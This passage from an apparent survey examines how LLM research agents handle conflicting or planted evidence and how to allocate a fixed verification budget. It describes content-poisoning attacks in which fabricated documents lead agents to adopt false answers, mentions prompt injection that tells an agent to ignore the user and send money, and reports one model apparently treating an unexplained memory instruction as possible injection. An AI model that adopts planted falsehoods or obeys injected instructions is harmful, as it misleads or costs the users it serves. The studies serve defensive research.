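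This depends on recognising the copies. A program that compared wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. A second program, which looked for names, dates and figures that were missing from the earlier article, caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4 and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had reworked from the same agency story or press release, because journalists usually add details of their own. Neither program can help if two outlets agree to publish the same lie without copying each other.

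Stronger models can weigh related reports almost perfectly when told how the reports are related. Shao and colleagues gave four models six reports about a yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly errors were correlated within each source. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports should count as 1.70 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them that weight, while Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them 2.64. When the three reports were pure copies, Haiku still gave them a weight of 2.91, almost as if they were independent.

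Builders often tell a model to count each source only once. This improved Haiku's answers when reports from the same source were copies or had strongly correlated errors, but worsened them when the correlation was 0.3 or zero. When the errors were independent, the two strongest models followed the instruction exactly and threw away good evidence, and their error rose from almost zero to about 21 percentage points. For a strong model, it seems better to describe how the sources are related and let it work out the weights. But on the open web, the agent isn't told the correlation, so it has to trace where each page got its information.

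*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents may provide much less independent information than their number suggests if they share a model family, a document collection or a tool. It also finds that a model is more likely to adopt another system's error when it already considered that wrong answer plausible. Two copies of a model tend to find the same wrong answers plausible, so a second copy is a poor checker.

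### One false summary among true records

So far the models have only had to judge evidence they were given, but an agent also has to decide whether to look for more. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 research tasks, each in two versions. In the clean version, the agent can work out the answer from records such as ledgers, delivery logs and staff lists. Two separate chains of records lead to the same answer, but no single record states it. The noisy version keeps the question and records but adds one ordinary-looking document that directly states a wrong answer.

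In one task, the agent must identify which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The records show that it was Brindle Components, but the added document, a short trade-magazine review, names Orison Fabrication.

| Model | Correct, clean version | Correct, noisy version | Clean successes that became the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
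| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points for the four models that did well on the clean version. Qwen's small drop doesn't show robustness, because it rarely solved the tasks even on the clean version. GPT-5.4 also lost 48 points in a different agent program, MiroFlow, so the result doesn't come from one program's design.

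The planted document seems to have made agents stop searching early. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.1 searches per task in the clean version and 4.5 in the noisy one. It always found at least one true record, but the share of tasks on which it found a complete chain fell from 45% to 16%. When the researchers put all the records into the prompt, GPT-5.4 solved every task without the false document and 91 of 100 with it. The model could usually resolve the conflict when it had the evidence, but it often stopped searching before it found enough.

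Other failures happened even though the agent had found the evidence it needed. In one task, GPT-5.4 retrieved a record showing that the supplier named in the false document had delivered a shipment 36 minutes late. By then it had also found enough to identify the right supplier. It retrieved that record again two searches later but still gave the false answer. It had run nine searches, compared with five in the clean version of the task, so more searching would not have helped.

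The apparent source of the false document made some difference. In the run used for follow-up tests, GPT-5.4 switched to a trade review's false answer on 84.0% of the tasks it had solved in the clean version. The rate was almost the same when the claim came from an official audit report (82.7%), but fell to 54.3% when it came from an anonymous forum post. The post was also more tentative, which may explain part of the drop.

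The researchers also tried three additions to the prompt. A general one told the agent to make sure the retrieved documents supported its answer, and to keep searching instead of stopping at the first plausible one. This raised accuracy on the noisy tasks from 12% to 28%. An agent could make sure the documents supported its answer and still be wrong, because a false summary supports the false answer.

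The other two additions were much more specific. One warned that summaries may directly state an answer and told the agent to compare them with the underlying records. The other required at least two independent records. Accuracy rose to 67% with the first and 64% with the second. But the researchers acknowledge that they wrote these prompts knowing exactly what the trap was. A builder who doesn't know what form a falsehood will take shouldn't expect such a large improvement, although comparing summaries with the original records is reasonable advice for many tasks.

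These tasks are harder than most ordinary research because the false answer was always stated directly and the true one only indirectly, whereas on the web a correct answer often appears in plain words too. When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a report that directly stated the truth, accuracy on the noisy tasks rose from 12% to 63%. Some initial trust in a trade review is also reasonable, since most are presumably accurate. But the agents were wrong to rely on it alone when they could have found the records with a few more searches.

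### Why a larger budget may not help

*DRNOISE* includes a mathematical model of how an agent can fail by stopping early. In the simplest case, an agent has read a false claim and needs $m$ more steps to find the evidence that refutes it. Before each step, it stops with probability $s$ and gives the false answer. If it completes all the steps, it always gives the right one. It therefore adopts the falsehood with probability

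$$1-(1-s)^m$$

If the agent has a 20% chance of stopping at each step ($s = 0.2$) and refuting the claim takes three steps ($m = 3$), it has a 51% chance of continuing long enough and adopts the falsehood the other 49% of the time. If refuting the claim takes six steps, it adopts the falsehood 74% of the time. A larger search budget makes no difference, because the agent chooses to stop while it still has searches left.

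Real searches don't always make progress. If each one has only a 50% chance of completing a step, with everything else the same, the agent adopts the falsehood about 70% of the time even with an unlimited budget, because unsuccessful searches give it more chances to stop. Better searches therefore find evidence sooner and give the agent fewer chances to stop before finding it.

If the same agent stops early only when it finds a direct answer, it could have perfect accuracy when nobody has planted a falsehood, so a test on clean pages wouldn't reveal the problem. The model shows that this can happen, but the researchers didn't estimate $s$ or $m$ for any real agent. The simplest case also leaves out failures like the late delivery, in which the agent had already found the refutation. If an agent ignored 8% of the refutations it found, roughly the rate for GPT-5.4 when its prompt contained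 all the records, the 49% would rise to 53%.

### False conclusions in long reports

Short factual questions have one right answer, whereas a research report can mention a false claim without accepting it. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents endorse planted false conclusions when writing reports on 100 open-ended questions. Their system, MisKnow-Agent, invents a false conclusion for each question and writes documents to support it. For a question about simulating catalysts, it invented a new feature of a chemistry program and claimed that the feature solved the problem and that 92% of research groups already used it.

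Two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, were each tested with three models. Without planted documents, no report adopted the false conclusion, as expected, since an agent is unlikely to invent the same details by itself. On average, 54.7% of reports adopted it with one planted document, 61.0% with three, and 58.3% with five. Repetition had less effect on these agents than on the small models that judged reprints, because one document was usually enough.

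A source's apparent authority had a moderate effect on whether agents adopted its false conclusions in their reports. They adopted 61.0% of false conclusions from prestigious-sounding institutions, 57.7% from medium-authority ones and 46.2% from low-authority ones. Style had a larger effect, with agents adopting 61.0% from documents written like scientific papers and 37.5% from social media posts. The documents' position in the search results had little effect.

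Timing had the largest effect. Reports adopted the false documents' conclusion 40.5% of the time when the documents appeared in the first search, and 85.5% of the time when they appeared in the last search before the agent wrote its report. An agent that retrieves a falsehood early may later find something that contradicts or displaces it, but there is little opportunity for this after the last search. This is a good reason to check late additions before using them, even if the agent has already checked everything else.

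The models could recognise these documents as misleading when that was their only task. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search all judged it misleading, and those five included all three models that ran the research agents. Yet as research agents, the same three models often accepted the documents' conclusions. This comparison is a little generous to the models as checkers, because a model that called every document misleading would have done just as well. But it suggests that the agents often failed to run a check that would have worked.

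Without defences, between 60% and 76% of DeerFlow's reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. The range fell to 37–57% when a general prompt instructed the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources supported it. It fell to 20–58% when a second agent instead checked the finished report claim by claim. With both defences, the range was 15–62%, and the weakest model did worse than with either one alone. The second agent searched the same collection, so it could find the planted documents again and mistake them for confirmation.

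Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, had similar weaknesses but was more influenced by a source's authority. It adopted 54% of the conclusions from high-authority sources and only 8% of those from low-authority ones. It was also more influenced by repetition. Its adoption rate rose from 27% when one document gave a conclusion to 54% when three did.

### Comparing the two studies

| | *DRNOISE* | Zhu and colleagues |
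|---|---|---|
| Task | Short answer from business records | Long report on an open-ended question |
| How to refute the falsehood | Find records that contradict it | Find contrary evidence, or discover that something doesn't exist |
| Without a planted document | 82–96% correct (four strong models) | 0% adopt the false conclusion |
| With one planted document | 1–26% correct | 54.7% adopt it |
| Less authoritative source | Adoption falls from 84% to 54% | Adoption falls from 61% to 46% |
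| General prompt to verify | Adoption falls from 84% to 69% | Adoption falls from 60–76% to 37–57% |

The adoption rates aren't directly comparable because *DRNOISE* counts only tasks that the agent solved in the clean version, while Zhu and colleagues count all completed reports. Still, both studies found that an obviously weak source reduced adoption, while upgrading an ordinary source to a prestigious one made little difference. A builder therefore can't solve the problem by having agents distrust forums, since false claims were more persuasive in respectable-looking documents.

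General instructions to verify also reduced false answers in both studies, but many remained. More specific instructions worked better in *DRNOISE*. Training on misleading pages is another possibility, covered in a later section. Neither study measured how often agents encounter planted documents in normal use, so these rates describe only what happens after an agent encounters one.

### Turning conflict into a score

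An agent could also use a separate program to decide whether its evidence is good enough. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) built one in *SURE-RAG* that assesses all the retrieved passages together. A small language model first compares the proposed answer with each passage and estimates the probabilities that the passage supports the answer, refutes it or does neither.

Averaging these estimates can hide a conflict between sources. Suppose the proposed answer is 40 mg. An old hospital page supports it with probability 0.90, the current label refutes it with probability 0.95, and eight pages about side effects do neither. The average is close to "neither", even though the current label strongly contradicts the answer. Using only the strongest support would be worse, because the program would ignore the label.

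SURE-RAG keeps the strongest support and the strongest refutation as separate numbers. It also measures how much the passages disagree, whether support and refutation conflict, how uncertain the estimates are, and whether the passages cover the whole answer. A simple statistical model combines these into probabilities that the evidence supports the answer, refutes it or is insufficient. The final score is

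$$s = P(\text{supported}) - \beta u$$

where $u$ combines the signs of uncertainty, including conflict, and $\beta$ sets how heavily they count. If the probability of support is 0.6, $u$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.4, the score is 0.4. The system answers only if "supported" is the most likely verdict and the score is above a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, though an agent could use the same low score as a reason to search again.

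On held-out examples from a benchmark of 4,026, SURE-RAG had an average F1 of 0.895 across the three verdicts, compared with 0.652 for averaging the passages. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.728 on a sample of 438 examples. Among the 30% of answers that SURE-RAG scored highest, 16% lacked proper support, compared with 26% with averaging.

However, the measures of conflict contributed almost nothing to this. Removing the conflict measure changed the score from 0.895 to 0.896, and removing the disagreement measure raised it to 0.906. This may be because no case contained both a passage that supported an answer and one that refuted it. Qiu and colleagues created refuted answers by changing the answer and keeping the original passages, so the relevant passages all refuted the new answer. Looking at passages together helps, but the test didn't measure how well the program would handle the conflict over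 the dose.

SURE-RAG also did poorly on a test of naturally occurring errors, with an F1 of 0.334 for unsafe answers, compared with 0.739 for GPT-4o. None of its measures shows whether passages share an origin, and if every retrieved passage is a copy of the same false page, there is no conflict to detect.

### Fact-checking as a security measure

Security researchers have mostly worried about prompt injection, in which a web page contains hidden instructions, such as an order to ignore the user and send money to a stranger. Many defences are designed to detect such instructions. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that an attacker doesn't need instructions, because a lie can have the same effect. Suppose a website offers airline tickets for £100 and promises to refund 90% after three days. An agent looking for cheap tickets might buy one without being instructed to. If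 the offer is real, this is what the user wants, so a filter can't recognise the attack from the wording. The agent has to find out whether the seller really gives refunds.

Schlichtkrull therefore proposes that agents apply the usual steps of automated fact-checking to what they retrieve, and also assess how trustworthy each source is.

Schlichtkrull gave 19 models 60 misleading documents about subjects such as charities, health and finance, and asked whether to include each one in a summary for a user. On average, the models included 89%. This fell to 39% with an added sentence refuting the document, 15% with a warning about the source, and 5% with both. Without either, almost every model included the fake charities every time.

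These figures show that models can use a correct fact-check, but the whole defence would work less well than the figures suggest. The refutations and warnings were written for the test and always right. Schlichtkrull notes that the best automated systems correctly judge only 60–65% of real-world claims. The test also contained no honest documents, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. In practice, false alarms would make an agent leave out real charities and genuine offers.

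Attackers also give an agent more reason to check high-stakes claims carefully before it pays for something or takes another step that is hard to undo. The earlier argument for checking these claims harder depended on their being no less likely to be false than others. When attackers are involved, high-stakes claims may be more likely to be false, because a seller can gain much more from lying about a dose or refund policy than about a founding year.

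Who controls the evidence also matters. An attacker can publish several rewritten versions of the same lie, or plant false pages where a fact-checking program is likely to search. Five reviews on websites that the ticket seller might own are very weak evidence about refunds. One record from a payment company or a consumer regulator would be much stronger, because the seller can't easily write it.

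## Dividing a fixed budget among many claims

Stakes, novelty and disagreement can all make a claim worth checking, but an agent may not be able to do every check they justify. A doctor may need the briefing in ten minutes, or a provider may limit the number of searches. Checking the founding year then leaves less time or fewer searches for checking the dose.

Suppose the agent has a list of possible checks. Check $i$ costs $c_i$ and has a value of $v_i$ before costs, worked out as in the earlier section on single checks. With a total budget of $B$, the agent should choose the set of checks that solves

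$$\max \sum_i v_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i x_i \le B$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the agent runs check $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem, after a hiker deciding what to pack under a weight limit.

The obvious method is to rank the checks by value per unit cost, $v_i/c_i$, and work down the list. This usually does well, but it can fail badly when one check needs most of the budget. Suppose the agent has ten minutes and three possible checks:

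| Claim | Check | Value | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline number | Dial it | 4 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Maximum dose | Ask a pharmacist | 35 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Insurance cover | Search insurers' websites | 9 | 3 | 3.0 |

An agent that follows the ranking dials the helpline first, which leaves nine minutes. That is too little time to check the dose with the pharmacist, so it checks the insurance cover instead. It ends with a total value of 13 and six minutes unused. Spending all ten minutes on the dose would have yielded 35.

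A simple fix is to compare the checks taken from the top of the ranking with the most valuable single check that fits the budget, and choose whichever is worth more. This always achieves at least half of the best possible total. Suppose the agent takes checks in ranked order until one doesn't fit. The checks taken and the one that didn't fit are together worth at least as much as any set that fits the budget, so one or the other must be worth at least half of the best total. If every check is small relative to the budget, the ranking alone does much better than half, because it falls short of the best total by less than the value of one check.

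Finding the exact solution isn't hard either, though estimating the values is. For 364 claims and a budget of 1,000 units, a standard method needs about 364,000 simple steps, which take a computer well under a second.

### A price for the budget

An agent usually reads claims one at a time, so it can't rank them all in advance. It can instead put a price on its budget, $\lambda$, and run a check only if

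$$v_i > \lambda c_i$$

$\lambda$ is roughly how much value the agent could get by spending one more unit of budget elsewhere. If it could get 2 units of value per minute from other checks, a three-minute check has to yield more than 6 units to be worth doing. A builder can estimate $\lambda$ from past tasks, then raise it if the agent keeps running out of budget and lower it if the agent has budget left over. If the agent could always buy more checks at a constant price, $\lambda$ would be that price, and the agent could decide about each claim separately.

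No value of $\lambda$ gives the right answer in the three-check example. Asking the pharmacist is worthwhile only if $\lambda$ is below 3.5, but then calling the helpline is worthwhile too, and the two together take 11 minutes, which exceeds the budget. An agent that uses $\lambda$ to choose checks still needs to set aside enough budget for any large check it expects to want.

The same $\lambda$ can determine how thoroughly to check a claim. In the earlier dose example, a check that caught 80% of false claims was worth 35.25, and one that caught 99% would be worth 44.75. Suppose the first takes one minute and the second takes ten. If $\lambda$ is 2, the agent should run the quick check and spend the other nine minutes on other claims, because the thorough check would add only 9.5 units of value in that time, or about 1.06 per minute. This is true even though the thorough check averages about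 4.5 units per minute over its full ten minutes. In general, the agent should choose the level of checking with the highest $v - \lambda c$.

### Three levels of checking for financial answers

In *BudgetVerify*, Jenq and Shen (2026) trained a router to make this kind of choice. A router is a small model that decides whether each item gets a treatment that uses few resources or many. They used FinQA, a set of 8,281 questions about company reports. Many of the questions require a calculation, such as a growth rate or a profit margin. Each question comes with the report's text and table, so the model doesn't have to search.

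A language model first writes an answer with its formula, the numbers it used, the unit and its confidence. The router then chooses one of three levels of checking. At the lowest level, the system accepts the answer. At the middle level, the same model looks for obvious mistakes, such as a number copied from the wrong year, and keeps the answer if it finds none. At the highest level, the model solves the question again without seeing its first answer. A calculator does the arithmetic, and a program tests whether the numbers appear in the report. The system replaces the first answer if the new one differs and its numbers appear in the report.

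To train the router, Jenq and Shen ran all three levels on the 6,251 training questions and recorded whether each final answer was right and how many tokens it took. They labelled each question with the level $t$ that had the highest

$$\text{Correct}_t - \lambda C_t$$

where $\text{Correct}_t$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $C_t$ is the cost. Suppose the levels cost 1, 1.5 and 4, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If the first answer is right, the lowest level scores 0.9 and wins. If only the highest level gets the right answer, it scores 0.6, against −0.1 and −0.15 for the others. If all three levels give a wrong answer, the lowest level wins again because it is the cheapest. The router therefore learns to predict whether a check would fix the answer, which is more useful than predicting whether the answer is wrong.

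The router can use only information available before the system runs a check. This includes the number of years mentioned in the question, the size of the table, the model's stated confidence, and warning signs such as an answer in dollars to a question about a percentage. Jenq and Shen tried four kinds of router and trained each separately for 26 values of $\lambda$. A single decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no rules, did worst. TabFM, a model pretrained on tables of data, generally did best.

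They tested the routers on 1,147 other questions with six models from the GPT-5.4 and Qwen families. For all six, routing gave a better trade-off between accuracy and token use than treating every answer alike. The first checks raised accuracy a lot, and further checking added less and less. Some routers came close to the accuracy of always using the highest level while using fewer tokens, and a few matched or beat it. Luck may partly explain those few results, because each curve shows the best of 26 routers as scored on the test questions. But the curves had the same shape for all six models, which is harder to explain by chance.

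It may seem strange that always using the strongest check could lower accuracy. The reason is that a verifier can replace a right answer with a wrong one. If a share $a$ of the first answers are right, and the verifier fixes a share $r$ of the wrong ones and spoils a share $b$ of the right ones, accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)r - ab$$

Suppose $r$ is 30% and $b$ is 5%. Checking everything raises accuracy by 9 percentage points for a model that starts with 60% of its answers right, but lowers it by 1.5 points for one that starts with 90% right, even if the checks use none of the budget. The loss comes from the false alarms described earlier, so a better model needs a more selective checking policy.

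An agent that checks retrieved claims would need to adapt this method. FinQA counts every question equally, but the agent should give more weight to a wrong dose than to a wrong founding year. The training labels also depend on knowing the right answers, which nobody has recorded for most claims on the web.

### Starting with the cheapest check

A router must choose a level of checking before it sees any results, whereas a cascade starts with a check that uses few resources and runs more demanding ones only if needed. *CEDAR* (Jayasekara and Trummer, 2025) uses a cascade to check claims that summarise a database, such as a news article's statement that an airline's two fatal accidents in one year were its first since 1995. A language model translates the claim into a database query, and a program runs the query and compares the result with the claim.

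The system hides the claimed number from the model. When the model could see the number, it wrote a query that just returned 2, which would have confirmed the claim whatever the data showed. Agents that check web claims could make a similar mistake by searching for the exact figure in the claim.

CEDAR starts with a single call to a cheap model to write a database query. If the query's result is implausible, it tries again or moves on to a more expensive method, ending with agents that can explore the database. CEDAR treats a result as plausible if it has the same order of magnitude as the claimed number, because false numbers in articles tend to be close to the true ones, so a result that is far off probably comes from a bad query.

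This test can fail when a bad query happens to return a number of about the right size. CEDAR then stops and may mark a true claim as false. If no method produces a working query, CEDAR marks the claim as correct. That may be reasonable for a tool meant to work like a spell checker, but a medical agent should report such a claim as unchecked.

Starting with the cheap method can save a lot. If method $i$ costs $C_i$ and succeeds with probability $A_i$, the expected cost of trying the methods in order is

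$$\sum_i C_i \prod_{j<i}(1-A_j)$$

Suppose a cheap method costs 1 and succeeds 70% of the time, while an agent costs 10 and succeeds 90% of the time. Trying the cheap method first, and the agent only if it fails, costs 4 on average. The reverse order costs 10.1. Either order succeeds 97% of the time if the two methods fail independently. But the claims the cheap method fails on are probably harder than average. If the agent succeeds on only 70% of those, the overall success rate falls to 91%. Jayasekara and Trummer acknowledge that independence is a simplification, but found that their cost estimates were good enough to choose a schedule.

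CEDAR's user sets a target accuracy instead of a budget, and the system looks for the cheapest schedule that should reach it. An agent with a fixed budget would have to lower the target until the expected cost fits.

Some checks also give a different result each time, so an agent may need to repeat them. In *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study how to certify as many candidate answers as possible on a fixed budget when each answer has to pass several noisy tests. The budget needed to certify an answer depends on how much each test uses and on how far the answer's average score is above the pass mark. Halving that margin quadruples the budget needed. Their algorithm concentrates on the answers that seem to need the least. They prove that it certifies as many answers as any reliable method could, assuming normally distributed noise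 and a tolerance for mistakes that shrinks towards zero. The proof leaves out budgets that are only just enough for one more answer.

In a test on 100 school mathematics questions, the algorithm did better than spreading the budget evenly, which certified almost nothing when the budget was small. But an agent that only maximizes the number of claims it certifies will start with easy ones like the founding year, so it would need to weight claims by their stakes. Repeating a check helps only if its errors are independent from one run to the next.

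### Sources with different prices

The cost of a check can also depend on where the agent looks, since many medical journals and professional databases charge for access. *When Knowledge Is Not Free* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets the price of a web passage at 0 for open sites such as Wikipedia, 1 for the general web, and 4 for professional or restricted sources. These prices are rough, because GPT-4.1-mini classified only the 20,000 most common sites and the rest got random prices in the same proportions.

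They compared five ways of choosing passages within a budget, including ranking by relevance per unit of budget and solving the knapsack problem exactly. No method was best in every test. With Qwen3-8B, the ranking did best on two sets of general questions and the exact knapsack solution did best on a third. An exact solution can do worse because it maximises the passages' total estimated relevance, even if some of them repeat the same information. For example, ten pages that give the same dose would all score highly. A variant that penalised repetition did best on one set of medical questions, but it wasn't consistently better.

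Larger budgets didn't reliably help. Of 50 combinations of model, method and question set, only ten scored best at the largest budget. Each score came from just 100 questions and had a margin of error of up to about ten points, so small drops mean little. The model received at most 30 passages whatever the budget, so a larger budget mostly replaced passages that used less of the budget with ones that used more. Still, if the passages that used more were generally more useful, more combinations should have scored best at the largest budget.

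Wu and colleagues then let an agent buy one passage at a time and decide when to stop. The table shows its average spending and its F1 score, which here measures how closely the words of its answer match a reference answer.

| Model and questions | Spent, budget of 20 | F1 | Spent, budget of 30 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, general (Natural Questions) | 0.50 | 49.9 | 1.06 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, medical (MedQA) | 5.08 | 68.0 | 4.72 | 69.0 |
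| Llama 3.1 8B, general (Natural Questions) | 13.47 | 46.8 | 15.54 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical (MedQA) | 18.39 | 60.0 | 27.01 | 56.0 |

Qwen used little of its budget and stopped early, while Llama used most of its budget on the medical questions. Llama used more when given a larger budget, but did no better. Even Qwen's agent did poorly on questions that combine several facts, with an F1 of 30.3 compared with 40.9 for the best fixed method. The agent could search only with the original question, which is a serious handicap when the second fact to look up depends on the first.

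In another test, the agent had to divide a budget of 100 among five questions before searching for any answers. On four of the five question sets, Qwen spent less than it did with a separate budget of 20 for each question and scored at least as well, but on the fifth it spent more and did worse. Llama usually spent less but often scored lower. Predicting which questions need more work is a separate skill, which a later section discusses using a benchmark called AllocBench.

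### One threshold for every kind of claim

If an agent has no estimate of $v_i$, it can use the model's uncertainty score instead and check every claim above some threshold. This works only if the same score implies the same chance of error for different kinds of claims. Suppose that 40% of company facts with a score above 0.8 are false, and only 2% of the rest. Suppose also that doses never score above 0.5, and that 10% of them are false whatever their score. An agent with a threshold of 0.8 would use its whole budget on company facts and never check a dose.

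*Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (Yang, 2026) tested policies for choosing which model answers to verify when the budget is too small to verify them all. The answers were to 500 short programming tasks (MBPP) and 5,000 mathematics problems (MATH). One policy divided each answer's uncertainty by the estimated amount of budget needed to verify it, then applied a single threshold to the result. Another sorted the answers into four groups by that estimate and used a separate threshold in each, so that it verified a similar share of every group.

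The table gives the hit rate, the share of verified answers that were wrong, for a budget of 10% of what verifying everything would require.

| Task and model | Random choice | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, LLaMA3-8B | 63.0% | 71.2% | 88.2% |
| Programming, GPT-4o-mini | 51.3% | 51.1% | 59.2% |
| Programming, Qwen3-8B | 55.1% | 63.6% | 67.1% |
| Mathematics, LLaMA3-8B | 60.5% | 84.8% | 79.9% |
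| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 24.2% | 52.4% | 32.2% |

Separate thresholds raised the hit rate by 17 percentage points in the best case and lowered it by 20 in the worst. A policy that kept adjusting one shared rule as results came in did not reliably beat the simple single threshold. On the programming tasks, the usefulness of the uncertainty score varied a lot between cost groups. It varied less on the mathematics problems, so dividing the checks evenly there probably meant passing over good candidates in one group to check worse ones in another.

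A policy with a higher hit rate does not always find more errors. Yang also reports how many answers each policy verified in each group for Qwen3-8B on the programming tasks with a 20% budget. If the four groups were equal in size, both policies found about 64 wrong programs. The separate thresholds needed about 101 checks instead of 107, but more of those checks were in the groups that take more resources to check, so the benefit was small or perhaps zero.

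Yang's solution is a gate that chooses between a single threshold and separate thresholds for each group after a trial on half of the data. It chooses separate thresholds only if they did at least as well as the single one in the trial and if both the error rate and the usefulness of the uncertainty score differed enough between groups. With a budget of 20%, the gate chose separate thresholds for all three programming cases and a single threshold for both mathematics cases. Its hit rate for Qwen3-8B on mathematics was 38.5%, compared with 30.7% for separate thresholds. For LLaMA3-8B on programming, it was 80.4%, compared with 67.7% for a single threshold. The drawback is that finding out which answers in the trial were wrong takes a lot of checking.

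The agent can still use a single $\lambda$ for the whole budget, as long as it doesn't treat a raw uncertainty score as the value of a check. A builder who had labelled a few hundred claims of each kind could convert the scores into probabilities separately for doses, dates and trial results. The agent could then use the earlier formula to calculate each check's value and compare it with the same $\lambda c$ for every claim. This should work better than separate thresholds, which give each group a similar share of the checks regardless of how many errors it contains.

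### Warnings that agents don't check

Those policies choose checks by formula. Nakayashiki's *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* tests how language-model agents choose when they can make only a few checks. In the main scenario, an agent has to help a struggling business and inherits six one-line notes, each linked to the record it came from. According to one note, the business should not repeat a targeted discount because it lost customers afterwards. The agent can choose two notes and open the records behind them. It then learns that a competitor has cut its prices again, which makes a discount tempting, and chooses one of five actions.

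In half of the runs, a newer record had withdrawn the warning. An agent that opened the discount's record would see the newer record directly below it, but the note hadn't changed. A medical agent would face the same problem if its notes warned against combining two medicines and a later safety review had cleared the combination.

When a note included the warning, six models from the Claude and GPT-5.6 families opened the decisive record in 20.1% of runs in the first experiment and 23.1% in a repeat with new wording. They opened the same record in 66.9% and 72.9% of runs when the note left the warning out. Stating the warning made agents much less likely to check it. Perhaps it made the matter look settled, but the experiments don't establish the reason.

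When the warning was out of date, the agents still followed it in 77.3% of runs in the first experiment, 74.7% in the repeat, and 74.7% in a different scenario about choosing a supplier. Agents that opened the newer record understood it. Across the first experiment and the repeat, they made the decision it supported in all 69 runs where they opened it, but in only 3 of the 231 where they didn't.

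Nakayashiki then replaced one of the two records the agent had asked for with the decisive one, keeping the budget the same. In the first experiment, this raised the number of decisions that agreed with the current record from 34 to 145 out of 150, a gain of 74.0 percentage points. The gain was 72.7 points in the repeat and 61.3 in the supplier scenario. The last figure is probably too low, because the scenario mistakenly said the current contract would expire in three days, when switching suppliers would take six weeks. Correcting the mistake raised the gain to 73.3 points. In a test on ten other models, the gain was 62.0 points.

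Two comparisons suggest that the content of the record mattered, not just that the agent received something it hadn't requested. Giving agents an unimportant record in the same way had little effect. Giving them the decisive record when the warning was still valid also barely changed their decisions.

The agents did better when they could check more notes, as the next table shows. Its last column gives the increase in decisions that agreed with the current record when one check went to the decisive note.

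| Checks allowed, out of six notes | Agents checked the decisive note | Random choice would check it | Gain from redirecting one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% | – |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% | 76.7 points |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% | 54.0 points |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% | 10.7 points |

With two checks, these models found the withdrawal about half as often as an agent picking notes at random would have. They beat random choice only when they could check four of the six notes, and an agent with hundreds of notes probably couldn't check two-thirds of them.

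A one-sentence instruction to prefer notes that state a limit on one of the possible actions worked much better than a moderately larger budget. In a version where three notes stated limits and one of the three was out of date, the instruction raised the number of decisions that agreed with the current record from 16 of 150 to all 150, still with two checks. Telling agents to prefer the oldest notes made no difference. Showing the date of the latest record beside every note had no clear effect either, possibly because several records had changed and the dates didn't show which change mattered.

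This success is partly due to the scenario. With two checks and three limits, an agent that followed the instruction and otherwise chose at random would find the outdated limit two times in three. With only one check, agents found it 43.7% of the time, against 33% by chance, and individual models ranged from 12% to 96%. The outdated limit also always concerned the most tempting action. If it had concerned something else, agents following the same instruction might have used their checks on limits that were still valid.

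The experiments also don't show how often such warnings go out of date in real use. If they do so very rarely, checking other notes may be sensible. Redirecting a check to the decisive record can only measure what agents lose, because it requires knowing in advance which record is decisive. However, an agent can often tell when only one note rules out its best-looking option. Checking that note could change the decision, so it should rank high unless the note is almost certainly current.

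### Pointing an agent to the right note

Sometimes a builder knows which note an agent should check and can say so in the agent's memory. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested how to word this instruction when the agent has a single check. Without any instruction, 88.3% of the checks went to a note that supported the agent's current plan, and only 1.7% went to the target note, which could have overturned the plan the agent wasn't following. The current plan strongly influences which note agents check. In a related experiment, changing one letter in the field that named the active plan raised the rate at which agents checked the target note from 10% to 88%.

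One version of the instruction gave only the target's label, "memory_73". Another gave a reason of the same length, telling the agent to check a record that could rule out a direction it wasn't planning to take. Six models checked the target 56.2% of the time with the label and 91.2% with the reason. Results varied widely between models. The three GPT-5.6 models checked the target every time with either version, while Claude Opus 5 checked it in none of the 40 runs with the label and all 40 with the reason. On nine other models, the check rate was only 7 percentage points higher with the reason, which could be chance.

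Some Claude models checked less when given both the reason and the label than when given the reason alone. When Nakayashiki added the label in parentheses after the reason, the number of runs in which Opus 5 checked the target fell from 40 out of 40 to 2. In another test, the number for Claude Fable 5 fell from 40 to 1. The GPT-5.6 models and Claude Sonnet 5 followed the combined instruction every time.

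Opus 5's rate recovered from 1 to 25 out of 25 when an added line said that the operator had set the instruction. The model may have treated the unexplained command in its notes as a possible prompt injection, but the experiment can't confirm this because the extra line also told the model to follow the instruction and made it more prominent. Allowing a second check worked almost as well, at 24 out of 25, because Opus 5 used its first check on something else and its second on the target.

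More checks of the right note didn't always lead to better decisions. When the warning was out of date, giving the reason took Opus 5 from never to always choosing the action that the current record supported, but it made Claude Fable 5.1 choose that action 32 percentage points less often. A builder who uses such an instruction should test its exact wording on the exact model, and measure the decisions as well as the checks. If they already know which record matters, it is probably safer to have ordinary code open it and put it in the prompt, since the models in the earlier experiments nearly always followed the current record once they had it.

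## When to stop checking a claim

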